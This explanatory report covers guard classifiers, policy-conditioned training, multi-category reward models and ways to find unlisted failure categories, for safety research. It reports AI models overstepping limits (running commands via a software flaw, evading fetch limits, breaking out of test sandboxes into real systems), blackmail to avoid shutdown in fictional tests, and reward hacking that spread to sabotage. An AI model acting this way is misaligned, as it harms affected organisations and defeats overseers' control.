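Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on Aegis 2.0. Its F1 for naming the violated category rose from 0.17 to 0.80 on Aegis 2.0 but fell from 0.19 to 0.02 on financial risks. It scored only 0.16 on AILuminate, even though the categories there are quite similar to those of Aegis 2.0. The model had apparently learned the Aegis 2.0 categories rather than how to apply whichever list was in its prompt.

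### Training on altered policies

A model always trained with the same policy can ignore it, because the policy never helps to predict the label. To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose Augmented Policy Training, which changes the policy from one example to the next. They started with 24,096 prompts from Aegis 2.0 and added one altered copy of each.

Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. For instance, a question about injecting drugs falls under category 5, controlled substances. If two unrelated categories before it are deleted, controlled substances becomes category 3, and the correct answer changes with it. A model that has memorised "drugs are number 5" now gets the answer wrong. For an unsafe prompt, the procedure always keeps at least one category that the prompt violates.

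In guideline editing, a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrites the policy so that a safe prompt becomes a violation. One prompt, originally labeled safe, asks for a list of perverse words to call someone. Claude adds a ban on lists of insults to the harassment definition, which changes the label to unsafe. When no existing category fits closely, Claude writes a new one. For example, a question about whether humans may eat any animal becomes unsafe under a new category for the ethical treatment of animals. Claude makes no edits for completely ordinary prompts.

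Liu and colleagues used this method on two small models and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on Aegis 2.0:

| Model and training | F1, Aegis 2.0 | Precision, financial | Recall, financial | F1, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, no safety training | 0.72 | 38% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Llama 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 99% | 55% | 0.71 |
| Llama 1B, altered policies | 0.87 | 90% | 78% | 0.83 |
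| Gemma 2B, no safety training | 0.82 | 93% | 72% | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 97% | 61% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2B, altered policies | 0.87 | 80% | 81% | 0.80 |

The Llama model improved from 0.54 to 0.83 and ended up ahead of Llama-Guard-3-8B, which is eight times as large. The Gemma model already did well on financial risks, and its score barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.80, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.75. For Gemma, altered policies mostly prevented the damage that safety training would otherwise have done, while keeping the improvement on Aegis 2.0. However, the share of wrong flags rose from 7% to 20%. On Do-Not-Answer, another set of unsafe prompts with some unfamiliar categories, Gemma's recall was 57% with altered policies, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning (64%) or without safety training (74%).

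Neither kind of alteration did well alone. For the Llama model, category deletion alone gave an F1 of 0.77 on financial risks. Guideline editing alone gave 0.67 because the model flagged everything, with 100% recall and 50% precision. This is probably because every edited policy in training came with an unsafe label, so the model could learn that an unfamiliar policy means a violation. Category deletion prevents this by pairing unfamiliar policies with safe prompts. Repeating the original data to reach the same size also gave 0.67, so the extra training alone didn't cause the gain.

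The financial test was less independent of the method's development than the word "unseen" suggests. Liu and colleagues used 800 other examples from the same financial dataset for validation while developing their models, and they told Claude to consider financial services, among other fields, when inventing categories. Neither choice trained the models on examples from the financial test set, but both could have biased the method towards finance.

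The medical test set and another based on regulations and company policies don't have the validation problem. The Llama model trained with altered policies caught 99% of unsafe prompts in the first and 77% in the second, compared with 94% and 60% after ordinary fine-tuning. But both sets contain only unsafe prompts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The untrained Llama model, which raises many false alarms, caught 95% and 90%.

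The method also includes no examples in which a violation becomes acceptable because the policy has changed. Its edits only turn safe prompts into violations. Liu and colleagues avoided the reverse because a harmful prompt may violate several categories, which makes it hard to rewrite the policy correctly. So if a company decides to allow something its classifier used to flag, such as swearing in an app for adults, it can't assume that this training will make the classifier follow the new rule.

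### A shared mechanism for producing harm

Evidence from inside language models seems to favour broad transfer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. They collected such answers from a jailbroken model and gave each weight w a score:

score = w × ∂L/∂w

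Here L is large when the model is unlikely to produce the harmful answer, and ∂L/∂w is how fast L changes as w changes. The score estimates the effect of setting w to zero. A strongly negative score means that removing the weight would make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues excluded weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, then set the remaining weights with the most negative scores to zero.

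Orgad and colleagues removed at most about 0.001% of the models' weights, or roughly 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then produced far less harmful content, even under strong jailbreaks, and kept most of their other abilities. When the researchers chose the weights using only malware examples, the models also became worse at producing hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. To keep the categories separate, the researchers left out examples that belonged to more than one, such as malware that steals personal data.

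This experiment measured what the models could write, so it doesn't show that a malware classifier can also detect hate speech. Orgad and colleagues found that writing harmful content and detecting it depend on largely different weights. After the removal, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The finding is therefore more relevant to how training changes an assistant's own behaviour than to what its classifiers will catch.

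### Why these results can all hold

Violence is harmful whether or not the safety training data mentions it, and a classifier's underlying language model has already been trained on a lot of text about violence. LEG could therefore still label violence correctly if the topic were left out of its training data. But a classifier can't work out from a general idea of harm that a bank's assistant must be impartial about investments. That rule exists only in the policy text, so a classifier that has learned to ignore the text will miss the violation.

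Both patterns appear in Liu and colleagues' results. Averaged over seven models, the miss rate on Do-Not-Answer was 3% for help with illegal activities but 75% for misleading information. On the financial prompts, it was 17% for personal information, which general taxonomies also cover, and 57% for lack of impartiality. Training with altered policies cut the small Llama model's miss rate for lack of impartiality from 92% to 45%.

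The company can expect some protection against an unlisted category if it resembles a listed one and the classifier has a general safe-or-unsafe output. It should expect much less if the category depends on a special rule. Writing a definition helps only if the classifier uses it. The company can easily check this by running the same 200 requests for share tips under a policy that forbids investment advice, one that doesn't mention it, and one that explicitly allows it. If the classifier flags 180 under the first policy and 170 under each of the other two, the definition accounts for only 10 of the flags. A classifier that follows the policy would flag nearly all of the requests under the first and almost none under the third.

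A definition that passes this check is worth using while the company collects labelled examples. For a severe category, the company should still train a dedicated detector once it has enough examples, because a new definition that works on clear cases may fail on borderline ones.

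## Building reward models category by category

Once the company has a detector for a category, it can also use the detector's score as part of the reward that trains the assistant. A gap in the taxonomy does more damage in training than in deployment. In deployment, an unlisted failure reaches the classifier only when the assistant happens to produce one or a user tries to elicit it. Training compares many possible answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it tends to find any failure that the reward model scores highly.

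### How training finds a gap

Suppose a restaurant owner asks for help with a pitch to investors. The reward is a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, minus 1 if a detector flags a failure from a list that includes fraud but not flattery.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pitch with realistic forecasts | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Pitch with invented sales figures (listed) | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
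| Pitch that assures the owner the plan can't fail (unlisted) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the flattering answer appears in 1% of samples, the chance that at least one of n samples contains it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The flattering answer has the highest reward, so it is chosen whenever it is sampled. That happens 1% of the time with one sample, 7.7% with eight, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

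Best-of-100 never selects a sample with invented sales figures if the detector catches them, but a recall that is good enough for screening can be too low for training. Suppose the invented figures also appear in 1% of samples and the detector has a recall of 95%. Then the detector misses them in 0.05% of samples, which keep their full score of 0.9, the highest of all. If the misses are independent, best-of-100 selects one of these samples about 4.9% of the time, nearly 100 times as often as one would appear in a single answer.

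A general safe-or-unsafe classifier helps less than you might expect from its recall. Suppose it caught 45% of the flattering answers, which is roughly LEG's recall on copyright when that topic was held out. Best-of-100 would still select a flattering answer 42% of the time.

Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself, so that high-scoring answers become more common in later samples. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, multiplied by a number β. In theory, the best possible assistant under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

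original probability × exp(reward / β)

The odds of flattery over honesty therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.15 / β). With β at 0.1, the factor is about 4.5, and flattery rises from 1% of answers to about 4%. With β at 0.03, the factor is about 150, and flattery reaches 60%.

Reward models have preferences that their developers didn't choose, so a helpfulness score might favour flattery, for example. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. The two groups ranked words about agency and words about communion (roughly, achievement and warmth) differently. In one pair of models, a large gap remained after training on more than 630,000 human preferences. A developer who checks only a list of failure categories wouldn't notice such a bias.

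### From written rules to rubrics

DeepMind made an early attempt to build a reward from separate rules with Sparrow, an assistant for answering factual questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the 23 short rules they wrote, such as "Do not offer financial advice." The researchers showed participants one rule at a time and asked them to make Sparrow break it. The participants then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

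A single classifier learned all the rules. It takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that the assistant broke that rule. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random violation above a random acceptable conversation, was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained on the same small set of conversations that only learned to tell safe from unsafe. With half the data, the gap was wider, at 0.81 against 0.69.

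For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues added the mean of the rule scores to a preference score, which predicts which answer people like best. An answer that certainly breaks one rule and follows the other 22 has a mean rule score of 0.96, so the violation lowers the mean only slightly. They also rescaled both scores, which restores some of the violation's weight. When Sparrow chose the best of eight answers for a user, it used the geometric mean instead, which falls to 0 if any rule score is 0. But the penalty is much smaller if the classifier is even slightly unsure. If it gives a 1% chance that the answer follows one rule and is certain that it follows the rest, the geometric mean is still 0.82.

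The finished assistant broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. It did not improve on several rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data for these rules, partly to protect the people doing the collecting.

Reinforcement learning also made one kind of bias worse. On ambiguous questions about social groups, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but a rule that judges one conversation at a time can't detect an assistant that rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists, because no single answer is a violation. Adding another category of this kind won't catch such failures.

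*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) measured helpfulness and harm separately. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it was harmless in all 14. They also ranked responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels. A positive cost means a response is probably unsafe.

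Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead. Training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. After three rounds, with new attacks on the model before the second and third rounds, harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In a separate comparison, the adjustable λ did better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

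But the average cost can meet the limit even when some responses are serious violations. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which is within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't even guarantee that the finished model's average cost meets the limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. Merging 14 categories into one cost could also allow a reduction in fraud to offset more encouragement of self-harm during training.

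*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, breaks the desired behaviour into simple statements called propositions. One is "Response contains a short apology", and another covers whether the response judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. When the assistant should refuse a request, a short apology with a plain refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks last.

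The total reward is

R = R_preference + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is the probability of proposition i, or of a combination such as "ideal refusal", and wᵢ is its weight. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of different quality to each prompt and minimised

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

averaged over all pairs. The loss is zero only when every better answer leads by at least 1 point. The fitted weights are therefore large enough to overrule the preference score on answers like the generated ones, but nothing ensures this for a kind of failure that the generated answers don't include.

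The method needed only 518 answers labelled by researchers, which they used to tune the instructions for the grading model. In a human evaluation, Mu and colleagues compared it with a model trained on much more human safety data:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
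| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model has the best F1 score, 97.1 against 91.7 for human safety data, but F1 weights the two columns equally. If equal numbers of requests risked each kind of error, human safety data would be better for a company that considers one unsafe answer more than about 4.5 times as bad as one unnecessary refusal.

Mu and colleagues had to fix the human data before this comparison. Only a third of its harmless requests came with a refusal marked as bad. The first model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test, even though the safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. With rule-based rewards, the grader directly penalises each unnecessary refusal during training.

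Since 2025, much of the work has used rubrics, which are checklists that a language model or a program grades. Each request can have its own rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the ordinary method of checking an answer against a known solution as a rubric with one item. With more items, the usual reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies item i and 0 if it doesn't. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that an answer can miss a critical item and recover the lost reward from easier ones. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to "contains no method of self-harm" and a weight of 2 to each of five items about tone and clarity. An answer that includes a method but satisfies all five easier items scores 10/15, or 0.67. A safe answer that satisfies only two of the easier items scores 9/15, or 0.60.

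Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, used rubrics to train AI agents that call tools such as web search. The rubrics have four parts, which cover which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe and whether it is helpful. If the agent breaks a non-negotiable item, that whole part gets a penalty score. The other parts can make up for some of the penalty because the final reward averages all four.

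Training with rubrics as the reward lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four agent safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, while using a guard model's safe-or-unsafe verdict as the reward lowered it to only 26.0%. Both methods reduced the model's score for ordinary tool use from about 84% to between 79% and 80%. Rubrics had a much smaller advantage for the larger Qwen3-14B, with a risk score of 24.8% against 27.7%.

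Training a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on the guard model's verdict reduced its risk score from 37.1% to 20.7%, but its score for ordinary tool use fell from 68.4% to zero. It was producing repetitive text or failing to call tools at all, and an agent that can't do anything gets a good safety score. The same thing happened with two other random seeds. Rubrics avoided this collapse, but Loye and colleagues still had to add a separate penalty to stop models from satisfying the safety checks by leaving out their reasoning.

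Rubrics can have the same gap as the investor pitch. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, but judges of the same quality without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model had satisfied the listed items while getting worse at things the rubric left out, such as factual precision and conciseness. A stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it, which makes sense because even a perfect judge wouldn't check items missing from the rubric.

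Several 2026 methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. Rubric Dropout removes some items at random at each training step so that the model can't keep optimising the same checklist, but it can't penalise a failure that was never on the list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the items during training in response to the model's mistakes, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. Both could fill gaps in a rubric, but only if some part of the process flags the new failure as a mistake.

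### Combining the categories into one score

The company has to turn several detector scores into one reward. Let H be the helpfulness of an answer, and let vₖ, between 0 and 1, be the score from the detector for category k.

| Rule | Formula | Can training trade one category for another? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | R = H − Σ wₖvₖ | Yes, at a rate set by the weights |
| Worst-category penalty | R = H − w × max vₖ | An improvement elsewhere can't offset a rise in the worst category, but the others can rise to the same level for free |
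| One limit on total harm | Maximise average H while average Σ vₖ ≤ d | Yes, as long as the total stays within the limit |
| A limit for each category | Maximise average H while average vₖ ≤ dₖ for every k | Not beyond any category's limit, though violations below the limit are free |

Suppose two answers are equally helpful. One scores 0.1 for fraud, 0.1 for malware and 0.6 for self-harm, and the other scores 0.3 for all three. If the penalty is the sum of the scores, with equal weights of 1, it is 0.8 for the first answer and 0.9 for the second, so the first gets the higher reward even though it probably encourages self-harm. If the penalty is the highest score alone, it is 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second gets the higher reward. But the first answer's fraud score could then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 without lowering its reward.

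None of the four rules completely stops helpfulness from outweighing harm. In the first two, a big enough gain in H can offset the penalty unless the weights are larger than the range of H. The limits apply to averages, so they can be met even when one answer is very harmful, as long as many others are harmless.

Separate limits suit a company that wants to control each failure category, but they are hard to apply to rare failures. If 100 in a million conversations encourage self-harm, a batch of 1,000 ordinary conversations averages 0.1 violations, far too few to tell whether the assistant is within its limit. The company has to train on requests chosen to provoke self-harm content, and the limit then applies to the violation rate on those requests, not in normal traffic.

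Unequal difficulty causes a further problem, because training tends to favour whichever reward is easiest to get. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. They measured how often at least one of four attempts was correct. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
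|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21% | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 22% | 9 |
| Adjustable constraint | 22% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58% | 175 |

In the four failed combinations, the model guessed instead of solving the problems. Using the lower of the two rewards, which is equivalent to a worst-category penalty, didn't help, even though wrong answers then received no reward. Short guesses were sometimes right, and training converged on them.

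The successful rule is a gate. With both rewards equal to 0 or 1, its formula is

R = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

When λ is 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. A company could replace correctness with safety and brevity with helpfulness. A harmful answer would then earn 0 no matter how helpful it was, a refusal would earn 0.5, and a safe and helpful answer would earn 1.

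The maths experiment is only indirect evidence about safety training, but refusal is a similarly easy way to earn reward because it satisfies nearly every safety category. The gate is also limited because Li and colleagues assume that one reward is more important than the rest and leave the case of several equally important rewards to future work. Fourteen safety categories would have to share a single gate, which would open for any undetected failure.

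In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights during training instead of using a gate, giving more weight to rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. This could keep the company from neglecting a hard category while improving the easy ones.

### When one failure leads to others

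Training a model to exploit some gaps in its reward can make it exploit others that it knows about. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit some of a reward model's biases, and it also exploited biases held out of that training. The model had already learned about these biases from synthetic documents, so the experiment doesn't show that it could discover new gaps by itself.

Also in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained models on examples of harmless-looking cheating. The models cheated in new ways in new settings, and some misbehaved more widely.

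Given these results, a gap in the reward is more serious than the single failure it lets through. If the company's reward model favours flattery, adding a flattery detector later might stop the flattery but not whatever else the assistant learned from being rewarded for it. After closing a gap, the company should therefore retest the other categories or retrain from a version of the assistant that never exploited the gap.

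### "Teaching Claude Why"

Good behaviour can spread too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that Anthropic's safety training had missed. In fictional tests, Claude models worked as agents that could read emails and take actions. In one, the model learned that engineers planned to shut it down, and it could blackmail one of them. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

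When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of the safety examples were ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the shortage of examples with tools was the main cause, and that the model had fallen back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning worked even worse, because that model also judged behaviour poorly in these situations.

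Next, they used the same kind of scenario, but with responses in which the model also explained its ethical reasons. That reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

Three million tokens of a very different dataset worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so Claude itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Claude wrote each answer and then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

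Without the revision step, misbehaviour was 19%, so moving to a different kind of conversation did little by itself. Most of the benefit came from the content of the answers.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In smaller models, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training also helped a little, though the model never needed the tools.

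### Principles or categories?

The strongest evidence for principles is that training Claude on advice to users changed how it acted as an agent. A developer can't write a category for every situation an agent might meet, and direct training on one situation may not carry over to another. After training on scenarios like the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

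However, Kutasov and colleagues mostly compared different sets of example responses, and didn't compare principles with a reward model built from categories. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward if the training tasks encouraged it, and their tests cover a limited set of situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in advanced models from that year, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

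The investor pitch shows how the two approaches differ. Training on principles might reduce flattery from 1% of samples to 0.1%. Best-of-100 would then select a flattering answer 9.5% of the time instead of 63%, but best-of-1,000 would bring the figure back to 63%. If a detector works, penalising flattery by more than 0.15 makes an honest answer win, however many samples there are. But the company can add that penalty only after somebody has noticed the flattery.

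Explicit categories are also better for rules that don't follow from general ethics, such as a bank's duty to be impartial about investments. With explicit categories, a developer can change one boundary without rewriting the assistant's whole character. Even Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak.

It makes sense to train on principles first, then add penalties for known failures, especially severe ones. The company should keep some detectors out of training and use them only for testing. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios similar to the tests can hide misalignment without greatly reducing it elsewhere. If the company trained against twelve of its fourteen detectors and violations fell only in those twelve, it would know the improvement hadn't spread. Once it added the other two to the reward, it would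 need new detectors for the next test.

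## Finding categories that are missing from the list

The company in the running example also needs to find failures that its taxonomy doesn't list, such as flattery. Its detectors for fraud, malware, self-harm and harassment weren't built to catch these.

### Why a category goes unlisted

A new capability can create a failure that nobody had reason to list. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action Claude took during tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. The cases had minimal impact, though some involved US government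 websites. Lists written for chatbots, like the three compared earlier, don't cover such actions.

Other failures fall between two definitions, like the earlier example of a chatbot that insults a nurse for being a nurse. Such a gap can last a long time because someone checking the hate detector and someone checking the crime detector would each be right to mark the insult as acceptable.

Some harm is visible only across many items. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single request can't show which. Training data has the same problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data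 can pass safety screening item by item and still make a model misaligned. A detector that judges one item at a time will miss this kind of harm, as Sparrow's rule against stereotypes did.

### Asking labellers

The easiest way to find missing categories is to let labellers report them. Ghosh and colleagues had labellers choose "Other" when a conversation seemed unsafe but fitted none of the core categories in Aegis 2.0. The labellers then picked from a list of possible extra categories or described the hazard in their own words, and explained their choice. The nine finer categories came from these answers.

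The team had probably thought of some of the nine categories already, since it gave annotators a list of suggestions. Many of the prompts also came from existing collections of attacks and risky questions, so annotators mostly saw kinds of harm that people had already looked for. A company that uses an "Other" label on its own traffic should find more categories it didn't expect.

Majority voting can hide a new category. Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three annotations for each item and used the majority verdict on whether it was safe. If three labellers each independently have a 30% chance of recognising an unfamiliar harm, most of them will recognise it only 22% of the time, but at least one will 66% of the time. A company looking for new categories should therefore also read the "Other" answers that were outvoted.

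A language model can write the descriptions too. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of why teams of AI agents fail at shared tasks, used GPT-4o mini to describe 700 failed attempts, with a prompt that deliberately listed no types of failure. The study then grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and required each theme's name to refer to behaviour a reader could observe, such as failing to clarify conflicting constraints. Without this rule, the model might have called every coordination failure "verification". A safety team could use the same rule to avoid a cluster called "inappropriate content".

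### Searching for unusual items

An ordinary classifier often puts an unfamiliar item into one of its known classes with high confidence, as Joseph, Paul and colleagues (2022) explain in *Novel Class Discovery without Forgetting*. Anomaly detection instead looks for items that differ from the training data, whatever their topic. AdaptiveGuard, for example, updates itself when a prompt's activations are far from those of its training prompts.

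Anomaly detection finds unusual items but doesn't sort them into groups. Joseph and colleagues developed a method that groups images from new classes while still recognising the old ones. It uses the old classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labels pictures of motorcycles as bicycles, the shared mistake suggests that the pictures belong together.

Their method assumes that all the unlabelled images come from new classes, but almost all of the company's conversations are ordinary, and most of the unusual ones are harmless. Suppose the company reviews the most unusual 1% of its million daily conversations, and an unlisted failure is ten times as likely as other conversations to be in that 1%. If there are 100 unlisted failures a day, reviewers will find about 10 of them among 10,000 conversations. They may find no flattery, because flattering answers look like other friendly answers.

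### Clustering real conversations

Clustering can find failures that look ordinary, provided they happen often. Anthropic described an early system for this in *Clio* (2024). A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the user's task. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers and groups summaries whose lists are close together. A model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy, so staff can start from broad topics. Anthropic contrasts this with evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which rely on knowing in advance what to look for.

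In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be working together, and the company removed them. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability, because the company didn't think it could anticipate every risk.

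Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing classifiers. A Claude model gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. Researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. In the clusters where they disagreed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example, and often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it won't reveal a harm that neither Claude nor the classifiers detect.

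Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Its privacy-preserving version also drops small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 chats, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026). Anthropic doesn't apply this limit in its safety work, but rare failures can still disappear through sampling. If one kind of failure occurs 20 times in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about two cases, which will probably end up in a larger cluster about something else. It helps to narrow the pool first, as Anthropic did with computer use. If all 20 failures occur in the 50,000 conversations in which the assistant uses a browser, the company can cluster all 50,000 and include every case.

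Clustering software can also produce meaningless clusters. *FailureScope* (2026) checked for this after grouping 1,253 difficult tasks mainly by which of 18 models failed them, with less weight on what the tasks were about. The 25 clusters weren't sharply separated, but a permutation test, which shuffles the data to see what chance would produce, showed that the models' overall failure rates couldn't explain the clusters. A safety team could run a similar test before spending weeks on a cluster.

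### Summarising one user's activity

One person can spread a harmful project over many dissimilar requests, which Clio might put in different clusters. Sumers and colleagues built a companion system for such cases. A model first condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens, so that hundreds of summaries, usually from one user, fit into a single prompt. A model then reads the summaries together and reports on the overall pattern, citing specific interactions that a reviewer can check.

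The prompt lists known harms but also tells the model to flag overtly harmful behaviour that the list doesn't describe. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly mention. When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to identify harm.

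A click farm could evade this system by using a new account for every few clicks, but Clio might then find the pattern across accounts. The company therefore needs both kinds of search.

Neither helps with conversations that the developer can't see. Clio left out trusted organisations whose data Anthropic had agreed not to retain. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a tool for such customers. According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), it helps them spot misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud.

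### Red teaming that rewards variety

Searching traffic finds a failure only after it has happened to a user. Red teaming can find it before launch, but an automated attacker that earns the same reward for every success tends to find one weakness and repeat it. A developer can reward variety instead:

reward = harm × (1 − similarity to the closest earlier success)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. A fully harmful result with a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one earns 0.1, while one with a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.8.

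The attacker will exploit weaknesses in how similarity or harm is measured. If similarity depends on wording, the attacker can keep getting rewarded for rephrasing an old attack. If the harm score comes from a classifier that recognises only listed categories, the attacker gets no reward for an unlisted failure, so the search can't find missing categories. The judge that scores harm should instead answer an open question, such as whether a sensible person would object to the answer, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

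*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search for failures of all kinds, followed by clustering. In successive Mistral and GPT models, the failures became less scattered and formed fewer, tighter clusters. Some of the remaining failures were in very narrow subjects, such as hyperfine splitting in atomic physics. If safety failures follow the same trend, an attacker that tries only broad topics will find fewer failures with each new model, even if serious ones remain in narrow topics.

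### Learning from incidents

An incident at one company can show another what to look for in its own records. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how this prompted Anthropic to review records of its own cybersecurity tests, where it found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

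Anthropic's first search was incomplete even though it had a clear target. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic noticed the omission and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanning them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passing 9.2 million (about 2%) to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

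Evidence of the fourth incident had existed for about seven months. When a company learns of a new kind of failure, it should therefore search its old records as well as watch for new cases.

### Training a classifier to notice what is missing

Most guard models have to choose from a list of categories, so they can't report that the right one is missing. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model that can do this, using about 87,000 texts, images and combinations of the two, labelled under a taxonomy of 11 categories and 28 subcategories.

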